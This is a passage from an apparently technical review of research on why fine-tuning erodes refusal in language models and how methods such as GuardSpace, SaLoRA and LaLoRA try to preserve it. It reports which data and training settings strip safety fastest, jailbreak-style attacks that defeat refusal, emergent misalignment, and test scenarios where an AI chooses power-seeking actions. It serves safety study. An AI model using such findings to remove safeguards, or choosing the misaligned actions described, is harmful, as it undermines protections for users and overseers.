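These comparisons mostly use harmful training data, which is a harder test than benign fine-tuning. On clean GSM8K data, standard LoRA raised the share of unsafe answers from 2.4% to only 8.8%, and GuardSpace kept it at 2.8%. The special initialization might contribute a larger share of the protection when there is less damage to prevent, but the ablation does not test this on clean data.

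Mixing safety examples into the training data, a simpler method than GuardSpace's constraints, can also preserve safety. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, both methods kept unsafe answers to 2.8%, and the simpler method scored 76.2% on GSM8K, compared with 70.2% for GuardSpace. On the two other models tested, GuardSpace was safer and more accurate.

Methods for learning many tasks in a row also differ in whether they constrain training or choose its starting point. O-LoRA, an earlier method, freezes each finished adapter and trains the next one in directions orthogonal to it, so its memory use grows with every task. *Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025) instead keeps a single adapter, starts each new task from an orthogonal basis taken from the previous adapter, and merges the result afterwards. The paper's bound on forgetting assumes that the model stays in the neural tangent kernel regime.

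### LaLoRA: a penalty instead of a ban

A projector allows no change at all in some directions and any amount of change in others. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, propose a graded alternative called LaLoRA, which keeps the standard start and adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is one of the adapter's weights, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the loss on the old data would rise if that weight moved. The method calculates it from squared gradients on a small sample of old data, or of similar data if the original is unavailable.

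As with L2-SP, each weight moves only part of the way to its new optimum, but here the fraction depends on Fᵢ. If the new loss has a curvature of 1 along a weight, that weight moves 10% of the way when λFᵢ is 9 and 91% when λFᵢ is 0.1.

With LoRA's usual initialization, the gradients for A start at zero, so every Fᵢ that belongs to A is also zero and the penalty restricts only B. The importance estimates for B's weights are calculated using the initial random A, so they can become outdated as A trains.

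Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. They chose one penalty strength that favored retention and another that favored learning. Each result below is the average of three runs.

| Method | Old tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| MiLoRA | 62.3% | 24.2% |
| Plain distance penalty, favoring learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
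| Plain distance penalty, favoring retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, favoring learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| LaLoRA, favoring retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |

Both penalties preserved more than MiLoRA's initialization did. The curvature estimates made almost no difference at settings that favor learning. They helped at settings that favor retention, because a strong plain penalty blocked much of the new learning. The plain penalty also did better here than the distance penalty that Kaplan and colleagues tested on new facts.

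Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish curvature estimates along with a model's weights. Developers could publish a null-space projector too. Users would then not have to find suitable old data, but anyone who downloads the weights can ignore both. Only a company that runs fine-tuning as a service can make its customers use them.

### Do a few hundred samples represent what must survive?

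All of these methods use samples to determine what to protect, so they work only if new examples of the old behavior use directions similar to those in the samples. For refusal, a few hundred prompts seem to be enough to pass current tests. Zhang and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned with GuardSpace still gave unsafe answers to 24.8% of harmful requests when the projector was built from 120 prompts. With more than about 220 prompts, the rate was between 4% and 6%, and adding more helped little. Results were similar across three different prompt collections.

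SaLoRA's main results are a less demanding test of this assumption. Li, Si and colleagues used 70% of the AdvBench prompts to build the projection and the remaining 30% to measure safety, so the test prompts closely resembled the protected ones. The paper also reports that SaLoRA resisted prompts with text added to defeat refusals about as well as the original Llama-3.1 model did.

The source of CorDA's sample somewhat affects how much factual knowledge survives. After mathematics training, Yang and colleagues measured 9.4% on NQ Open when the sample was NQ Open questions, 8.9% with TriviaQA questions, 7.2% with encyclopedia text, and 4.2% with no sample. On TriviaQA, the encyclopedia version scored 42.9%, slightly below standard LoRA. A loosely matched sample may therefore protect some knowledge but not the rest.

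A larger and more varied sample leaves the adapter fewer directions to use, because each new direction in the sample becomes off limits. In the two-dimensional example, sampling both (1, −1) and (1, 1) leaves no null space. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but a developer who wanted to protect facts, refusals, several languages and programming ability together might still leave the adapter too few directions. The main experiments with CorDA and LoRA-Null measure facts but not refusals, while those with SaLoRA and GuardSpace measure refusals but not factual recall, so they don't show whether one adapter can protect both.

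### Does safety need directions of its own?

Some researchers doubt that safety occupies a separate part of a model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version and extracted the strongest directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the chat models on mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay in these directions.

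The directions made both updates more effective than random directions did. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful update. Directions obtained from training on safe answers alone had the same effect. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model is generally sensitive to change in these directions.

Next they trained on mathematics with 20% harmful examples and removed the same directions from the finished update. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. The main directions of the harmful update also overlapped more with those of the mathematics update than with those of the update that had made the model safe. The models' internal activations showed no separation either, since activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

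On this evidence, Ponkshe and colleagues argue that subspace defenses, including SaLoRA, face fundamental limits. The argument is strongest against methods such as Safe LoRA, which edit an update after training. By then, the same directions may carry both the new skill and the damage, so removing them reduces both. A constraint during training gives the optimizer a chance to fit the new data another way.

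GuardSpace's projector also depends on a weaker assumption than separability, which would require directions that only safety uses. The projector needs only enough directions that harmful prompts barely use for the adapter to learn the new task. Harmful and harmless prompts can share all of their strongest directions without violating this assumption, although the adapter then has to work with the weaker ones. GuardSpace's accuracy on GSM8K suggests that Llama-2-7B-Chat had enough of these directions for school mathematics. SaLoRA assumes more, because it relies on 32 output directions to carry most of what is needed for refusal.

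The overlap would matter more if the new task resembled the protected prompts. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model to answer questions about poisons, which probably produce activations much like those from some harmful requests. A constraint that preserves the model's responses to those requests could prevent it from learning the task. The SaLoRA and GuardSpace experiments used general instructions, commonsense questions, sentiment, news topics and school mathematics, so they don't test this case.

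### Comparisons at a single learning rate

Tang and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 0.00002. Comparisons that tune the learning rate show that standard LoRA often needs a much higher one, so LoRA probably learned less mathematics in this comparison than it could have. PiSSA's sharper start makes the same rate act like a higher one, which may explain why it both learned and forgot more. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* similarly attributes the success of initializations based on singular value decomposition to larger updates, not to the knowledge they supposedly draw on.

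This problem weakens claims about learning more than claims about retention. A higher learning rate would have helped standard LoRA learn but probably also made it forget more, so LoRA-Null's lead in retention might have grown. Full fine-tuning is a stronger baseline, because Liu and colleagues found that at low learning rates it could match or beat LoRA's trade-off between learning and retention. To settle this, researchers would have to compare retention at equal progress on the new task, over a range of learning rates for each method.

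The learning rate is a much less likely explanation for GuardSpace's main result. The two runs that used its initialization differed only in the projector and reached almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, but one gave unsafe answers to 52.0% of harmful prompts and the other to 3.6%.

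## Why refusal is lost after harmless fine-tuning

GuardSpace's projector can preserve refusal, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training data destroy it. If the cause is already visible in the starting checkpoint, a developer could measure the risk before releasing the weights, but measuring the checkpoint won't be enough if the loss depends mostly on the data or the training settings.

### Examples that pull against refusal

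By the first-order rule, a training step makes refusal less likely if the new example's gradient resembles the gradient for answering a harmful request, even if the example itself is harmless. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson used this idea to rank ordinary instruction data, and argued that a small part of the data causes most of the damage. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 100 examples selected by He, Xia and Henderson's method raised the attack success rate (ASR) above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

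Researchers call this explanation gradient conflict. If it is right, ranking data by their conflict at the starting checkpoint should predict which data damage refusal most, and fine-tuning on data with little conflict should leave refusal intact.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) partly replicated this result in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, scoring harmfulness from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score was 3.70 with the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples and 1.76 with 100 random ones. With LoRA, the top-ranked examples did no more damage than random ones (1.18 against 1.31). On Qwen3-1.7B, the top-ranked examples did more damage than random ones with both methods, but the difference was less than a point.

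Reddy and colleagues tested the idea in reverse by removing suspect data. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training collection, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, and dropped the top 20%. They then trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with harmful requests followed by text optimized to defeat refusal. Attack success fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an OLMo model. When a language model instead read the examples and chose which 20% to remove, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%.

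So the gradients contained information that was not apparent from the text, although most of the attacks that had worked before still worked. The gradients came from a smaller model than the three that Reddy and colleagues trained, so a ranking that transfers between them must reflect the data at least as much as the checkpoint.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, checked the order of the whole ranking, not just its top. They divided each ranked dataset into five groups of 1,000 examples and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. These are the ASRs for Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly:

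| Predicted risk | Ranking of He and colleagues | Ranking of Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 3.5% | 71.3% |
| Second | 28.9% | 29.5% |
| Middle | 38.7% | 10.2% |
| Fourth | 22.4% | 7.3% |
| Lowest | 15.6% | 2.6% |

Across three models and two datasets, the older gradient ranking put the groups in the right order in one of six cases. The two versions of the newer ranking together did so in 10 of 12. The newer ranking compares the update from each example with two reference directions, one toward a harmful version of the model and one toward a safer version.

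However, the newer score depends on more than the starting checkpoint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculate it at weights where safety is especially sensitive to change, including a checkpoint saved partway through fine-tuning. When they used less sensitive weights, the attack success rate for the highest-risk group dropped from 71.3% to 38.4%, and the groups were no longer in order. The scores did transfer between Qwen and Llama models, which again suggests that much of the risk lies in the data.

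Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on low-conflict data is safe. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it that they had trained further to refuse, one on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000. Fine-tuning on random sets of 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to between 63% and 83%. The 100 examples with the least conflict still raised it to between 53% and 55% when ranked by He and colleagues' method, and to between 62% and 71% when ranked by a second method.

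Guo and colleagues describe random, high-conflict and low-conflict data as doing comparable damage, and conclude that conflict affects how much refusal is lost but isn't necessary for the loss. Low-conflict data did less damage than random data in five of their six comparisons, which fits their conclusion better than their description of the damage as comparable. Their tables include no results for high-conflict data. They also ranked conflict only relative to other Alpaca examples, so even the lowest-ranked examples may have contained some.

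A simpler predictor, how far the new answers differ from those the model would have given, performed poorly in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Across nine harmless datasets, the share of training inputs that the model initially refused had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the later loss of refusal. Each result came from a single run, but a strong relationship should still have been visible. The loss depended more on whether the model could fit the new answers with a narrow rule that left its other refusals unchanged.

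### Measuring how sensitive refusal is

If almost any 100 examples can damage refusal, the cause may lie partly in the model. Guo and colleagues looked for it with the Fisher matrix, which estimates how strongly a behavior reacts to small changes in the weights. They took harmful requests paired with refusals and calculated, for each pair i, the gradient gᵢ of the log probability of the refusal. The matrix is the average of the products of each gradient with itself:

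F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

For a small change Δθ in the weights, the model's answers to harmful requests move away from the original ones by about

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Suppose a model has two weights and F has rows (100, 0) and (0, 1). Moving the first weight by 0.1 changes the answers by 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 changes them by only 0.005. The eigenvalues of F are 100 and 1, and the largest, 100, is the sharpness.

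Refusal depended on few directions. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue for refusal was 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. The extra safety training reduced the sharpness of refusal about a hundredfold in most layers.

Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples partly reversed this drop in sharpness, but only near the output. Sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, while it rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block. In a parallel test on a model trained to answer science questions, sharpness in that matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

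This 11.2-fold rise in sharpness may be a symptom of the lost refusals as well as a cause. If a refusal has probability p, the gradient of its log probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. A fall in p from 99% to 90% makes this gradient ten times larger and its square a hundred times larger, so a model looks sharper by this measure as it becomes less sure of refusing. This effect can't fully explain the rise, because it would tend to raise sharpness in every layer. But Guo and colleagues measured the rise after the damage, so it helps locate the failure but doesn't predict it.

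Training that favors flat regions offers a more direct test. Guo and colleagues tried an adaptive form of sharpness-aware minimization, which calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. They also tried LoRA, which restricts the update without aiming for flatness. These are the ASRs for the three Llama models after training on Alpaca:

| Starting model | Method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
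|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Instruct | Sharpness-aware | 6.2% | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Instruct | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 safety examples | Full fine-tuning | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| 256 safety examples | Sharpness-aware | 0% | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| 256 safety examples | LoRA | 0% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | Full fine-tuning | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
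| 10,000 safety examples | Sharpness-aware | 0% | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| 10,000 safety examples | LoRA | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Refusing every test request before fine-tuning did little to predict how safe a model would be afterward. The model with 256 extra safety examples refused them all at first, yet it ended up less safe than the ordinary instruct model, which had initially answered 6.2% of them. The flattened model also lost most of its refusals. A model trained to refuse with DPO went from answering 0% of requests to answering 67%.

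Sharpness-aware training helped only modestly on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B it helped much more, cutting ASR after 100 examples by 31 to 54 points, but this advantage shrank with 5,000 examples and disappeared for the ordinary instruct model. LoRA did better throughout. With 5,000 examples, the Qwen models' ASR was 9% to 21% with LoRA and 58% to 69% with full fine-tuning, so LoRA's protection weakened with more examples but didn't disappear. Since LoRA doesn't aim for flatness, how much the model changes may matter more than sharpness. Guo and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal amounts of learning, so LoRA may simply have changed the models less.

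### What happens near the output

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Guo and colleagues took the model's internal state after each layer, at the point where its answer begins, and fed it directly to the output layer, which scores possible next words. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

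They then ran the same harmful request through the model before and after fine-tuning, and copied the internal state at one layer from one version into the other. Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. Copying it in the other direction made the original model favor compliance.

The 96.9% figure is less informative than it looks because the output layer calculates the first word's scores directly from the final state, so copying that state almost copies the answer. The smaller effect of copying earlier states is better evidence, and suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers can turn even a safe version's intermediate state toward compliance. But the researchers replaced the state at only one position in the text, so the later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's own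 states for the words of the request. The test supports a role for the late layers but doesn't show that the damage is confined to the last one.

### Does the model still recognize harm?

Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's representations of harm intact and disrupts only the late step that turns them into a refusal. Li, Si and colleagues, who developed SaLoRA, had found large changes in the representations themselves. They trained a linear probe on each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe responses from harmless prompts. When they applied the same probes to versions of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer.

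The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because an unchanged probe can fail even if the activations still contain all the information. Suppose harmful requests produce the activations (2, 0) and harmless ones (0, 2). A probe subtracts the second number from the first and labels a request harmful if the result is positive. If fine-tuning lowers the first number by 3, the activations become (−1, 0) and (−3, 2), and the probe's results are −1 and −5. It now labels both requests harmless, but a new probe with its threshold at −3 would separate them.

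The SaLoRA measurement therefore shows that the features moved, but doesn't show that the model lost the information. The move alone could still break refusal because later layers whose weights have barely changed would misread the moved features, just as the old probe does. To test whether the information was lost or only moved, researchers could train new probes on the fine-tuned model, using a model without safety training as the baseline.

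If refusal is lost because fine-tuning moves certain features, holding those features in place should prevent the loss. SaLoRA's projection prevented most of it in the original experiments, but a later comparison found no such benefit. For Qwen3.5-4B, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports average harm scores between 0.54 and 0.66 with SaLoRA on three tasks, about the same as with plain fine-tuning and up from 0.35 for the original aligned model. Either the projection missed the features that refusal depends on in this model, or refusal failed in some other way.

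Quick recovery is the main evidence that some effect of safety training survives fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with a few examples, and also without any training, by starting each answer with a short apology. The apology reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256. They argue that an apology teaches the model nothing, so the knowledge needed to refuse must have survived.

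But a model without safety training might also continue an apology with a refusal, because such sentences usually continue that way. The stronger evidence is that the same opening worked much better in the model with more safety training, so the two models probably differed in what they had kept. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning displaces safe behavior without erasing it, because the shape of the loss on harmful content stays much the same across fine-tuning methods.

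How much refusal a model appears to lose also depends on the test. On StrongReject, another collection of harmful requests, the instruct model resisted 44.8% of requests. Training on 10,000 safety examples raised this to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it to 47.0%, roughly undoing the extra safety training. On the main test, the same fine-tuned model was far less safe than the original instruct model, with an ASR of 59.6% compared with 6.2%.

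### How curvature could steer updates toward refusal

If refusal depends on only a few directions in weight space, it is not obvious why training on an unrelated task would disturb it. For a random change to n weights, the expected share of its squared length that lies within d given directions is d/n. With 8 sensitive directions among 16.8 million weights, that is about one part in two million.

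Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can start out avoiding the sensitive directions and then curve into them. If g is the gradient of the new loss at the starting weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg

after a short training time t. The first term may have no component along a sensitive direction, but the second can.

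For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, which both start at zero, and refusal is sensitive only to y. The new loss is

½(x − 1)² − ½xy + ½y²

At the start, the slope of the loss is −1 along x and zero along y, so the first step changes only x. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss. While the training time t is small, x grows in proportion to t, and y is about t²/4. The damage to refusal is proportional to y², and so to t⁴, which means that doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times larger.

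This is the fourth-power law that Springer and colleagues prove for early training. Curved paths like this can occur even in a linear model. The guarantee for linear models covers only directions orthogonal to every training input, a stronger condition than being orthogonal to the first overall gradient.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but their proof assumes that the starting model gives exactly the desired answers on safety data, that the first gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions, and that the curvature then pushes training into them. They did not measure this last effect because it would take too much computation. In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed no loss of safety after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school mathematics. Its harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either dataset.

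Springer and colleagues measured how strongly each completed update acted on the sensitive directions, using an overlap score calculated from the change in the weights and the Fisher matrix for safe answers. With full fine-tuning, this score mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones, but it failed for the Alpaca examples chosen by gradient ranking. With LoRA, it didn't clearly track harmfulness. They present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. It can be used for that, but it requires the finished update, so it can't be used to predict from the starting checkpoint what fine-tuning will do.

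They also argue that null-space projections protect safety only temporarily, because training later curves back toward the sensitive directions. This objection is reasonable for methods that project only the first update or project onto directions that become outdated. It applies less to GuardSpace, which applies its projector throughout training.

### How far the weights can move

A different explanation for sudden failure is that refusal withstands changes to the weights until they reach a certain size. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four chat models, scaled to the size of each layer. Refusal stayed almost constant up to some distance from the starting weights and then collapsed, while accuracy on exam questions declined gradually from the start. They call the region of stable refusal the "safety basin".

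The VISAGE score predicts how easily a model will lose refusal, using only the starting checkpoint. It is 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, averaged over random changes to the weights of up to half their size. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3, so Vicuna should lose refusal more easily. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, ASR was 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, it was 95.4% for Llama and 96.7% for Vicuna.

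The forecast got the order right, but two models that both collapsed are weak evidence for it, and the test used harmful data instead of benign data. The score also depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), not just the weights. Removing that prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

Random changes are also a poor guide to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning moves a model's weights in particular directions. *AsFT* (2025) also defines the basin by random changes, but it then examines the line between a model's unaligned and aligned weights. Moving along this line preserved safety, and *AsFT* associates moving at right angles to it with rapid loss of safety. But in a model with billions of weights, nearly every random direction is at right angles to any given line, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate moderate changes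 in such directions. The rapid loss must therefore come from particular directions, which a score averaged over random ones will mostly miss.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's weights as they fine-tuned it on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily toward those of a harmful version of the model. Most of the movement came early, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. This looks more like crossing the edge of a basin than like the fourth-power law, in which damage speeds up because the movement does. The pattern isn't universal, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost safety more evenly when they trained it on Alpaca.

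### How much depends on the training settings

Some of these failures may come from training more aggressively than the task requires. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor optimization choices, rather than an inherent trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. They reduced the share of unsafe responses, initially 16%, by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

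Early experiments by Qi and colleagues show the same pattern. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness score was 16% to 24% at a learning rate of 0.00002, depending on the batch size, and 32% to 46% at 0.00005. None of these settings fully preserved refusal. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also finds that harmfulness depends on the learning rate, and suggests a conservative rate as a simple safeguard.

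Guo and colleagues used the higher of these two rates for full fine-tuning. Their run had only 25 steps (five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20), yet the instruct model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, losing almost a third of its margin above guessing. Its accuracy on science questions fell by a similar number of points after they had trained it on that subject. Refusal still declined more, but the run also did substantial damage to other abilities. The evidence that refusal is unusually fragile is stronger for Qwen2.5-7B, where MMLU fell by less than 5 points while ASR rose by 56.

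Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a much lower learning rate, 0.000005, when they fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Even the group of examples with the highest predicted risk produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.7%. The same group produced an ASR of 71.3% in their LoRA runs, which used a learning rate ten times higher. LoRA normally needs higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it shows that the same data can do very different amounts of damage.

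Even carefully chosen settings may not fully preserve safety. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how well fine-tuning can combine safety with a new ability. The limits depend on how similar the safety data are to the original alignment data, how much the contexts of the two tasks overlap, and the shape of the safety loss around the aligned weights. These limits are compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, because a badly tuned run can do far more damage than the limits require. Determining how much of the damage is avoidable would require comparing runs that have made equal progress on the new task.

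The fine-tuning data can determine whether a model becomes more or less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, that developers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one test. The rate was 10.3% after training on following instructions, 35.1% after training on mathematics, and 55.7% after training on general conversation. The base model had not yet learned to refuse reliably, so these results don't measure whether refusal survives fine-tuning.

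## How the amount and timing of earlier training affect survival

A chat model learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, and from far less data than it needed to learn grammar and facts. If behavior learned early and from plenty of data is harder to remove, this could help explain why refusal is so easy to lose. Developers might then do better to teach it sooner. The evidence partly supports this idea, but more pretraining can also make a model easier to damage.

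### Does fine-tuning return a model to its pretrained behavior?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further fine-tuning tends to pull an aligned model back toward its pretrained behavior, which the paper calls elasticity. The paper treats a language model as a compressor of text. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. Training reduces the average number of bits. A model of limited size saves the most bits by compressing its largest dataset well, even at the expense of smaller ones.

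Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (alignment) and an even smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, compression of both D₁ and D₂ gets worse, and up to a constant factor

(rate of change on D₂) ÷ (rate of change on D₁) ≈ (size of D₁) ÷ (size of D₂)

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, alignment deteriorates roughly 10,000 times as fast as pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a soft one joined to its end. The same force stretches the soft spring much further.

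This theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas fine-tuning comes last and uses only the new data. The large ratio also depends on the paper's assumptions. If the three datasets have no responses in common and the model learns their combined frequencies exactly, adding D₃ lowers the probability of every response in D₁ and D₂ by the same factor. Ji and colleagues assume that a few responses are very common and most are rare, following a Pareto distribution, and they name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

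Their experiments don't depend on the theorem. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into thirds, saved a checkpoint after each third, and collected answers from every checkpoint. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This could reflect a pull toward the pretrained model. But the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply be easier to predict, and the later checkpoints had already passed through the earlier states.

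In another experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. Safety dropped steeply at first and then leveled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion).

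Training on unsafe answers pushes a model toward unsafe behavior whatever it learned in pretraining, so the decline alone doesn't show a return to the pretrained state. The decline may also have leveled off because little safe behavior remained to lose. Guo and colleagues saw the opposite order with harmless fine-tuning data, where the model trained on 10,000 safety examples kept more of its refusals than the one trained on 256.

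### Swapping the instruction data

Exchanging fine-tuning data between models is a more direct way to compare the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on either its own instruction data or the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with 90% survival to one with 10% mortality.

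Each bias has a score from −1 to 1, so a model's 32 scores define a point in space. The average distance between models was 1.18 if they shared their pretraining and 1.33 if they didn't. It was 1.24 if they shared instruction data and 1.28 if they didn't. Pretraining therefore mattered more, although the groups still overlapped heavily. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

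OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so some of the effect may not come from pretraining data. The biases may also have emerged during fine-tuning rather than survived from pretraining. One test measures whether a believable conclusion affects a model's judgment of a valid argument. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. After fine-tuning on their original instruction data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the data, most of the models kept these opposite directions. Pretraining seems to have determined how each model would respond to instruction tuning, even where the pretrained model did not yet show the bias.

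### Adding examples of good behavior to pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model behaves better if its pretraining text describes AI systems that behave well. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a stage that uses higher-quality text and comes before chat training. One model received the ordinary text. Another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

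The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions, so they kept the other 1,503 separate to check whether the effect generalized.

Before chat training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the questions with matching documents. The rate was 31% after filtering, 51% with documents about bad behavior and 9% with documents about good behavior. All the models then received the same post-training on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, followed by DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the misalignment rate was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with documents about good behavior. On the questions without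 matching documents, the rates were 31% and 7%.

The difference therefore survived a substantial amount of later training. However, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test, so post-training did not teach the tested behavior well or train against it. The test also has a small model choose between two actions, and its choices may not predict what a model does when it can act.

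Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed close to their levels at the end of post-training and did not return toward the pretrained levels. They therefore report not finding the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe. However, this was a fairly weak test because the models had already trained on similar data.

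The protection failed when the new data were harmful. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models developed it, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently reduced it.

### Early exposure, late exposure, or both

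Tice and colleagues also varied when the synthetic documents appeared. Some models were trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, others only in midtraining, and others only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table gives misalignment rates on the questions with matching documents. The rates after post-training were measured with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the wording of the earlier test.

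| Synthetic documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Good behavior, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behavior, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behavior, at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad behavior, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behavior, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behavior, at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Documents about good behavior had the largest immediate effect when they came last, but much of that extra effect disappeared in post-training. Documents spread throughout training had a smaller effect at first and a slightly larger one after post-training. But there were also more of them, about 5.5 billion tokens compared with about 500 million in the later stages, so their small advantage may come from quantity instead of timing. A developer with a fixed amount of such text might do just as well by adding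 it at the end.

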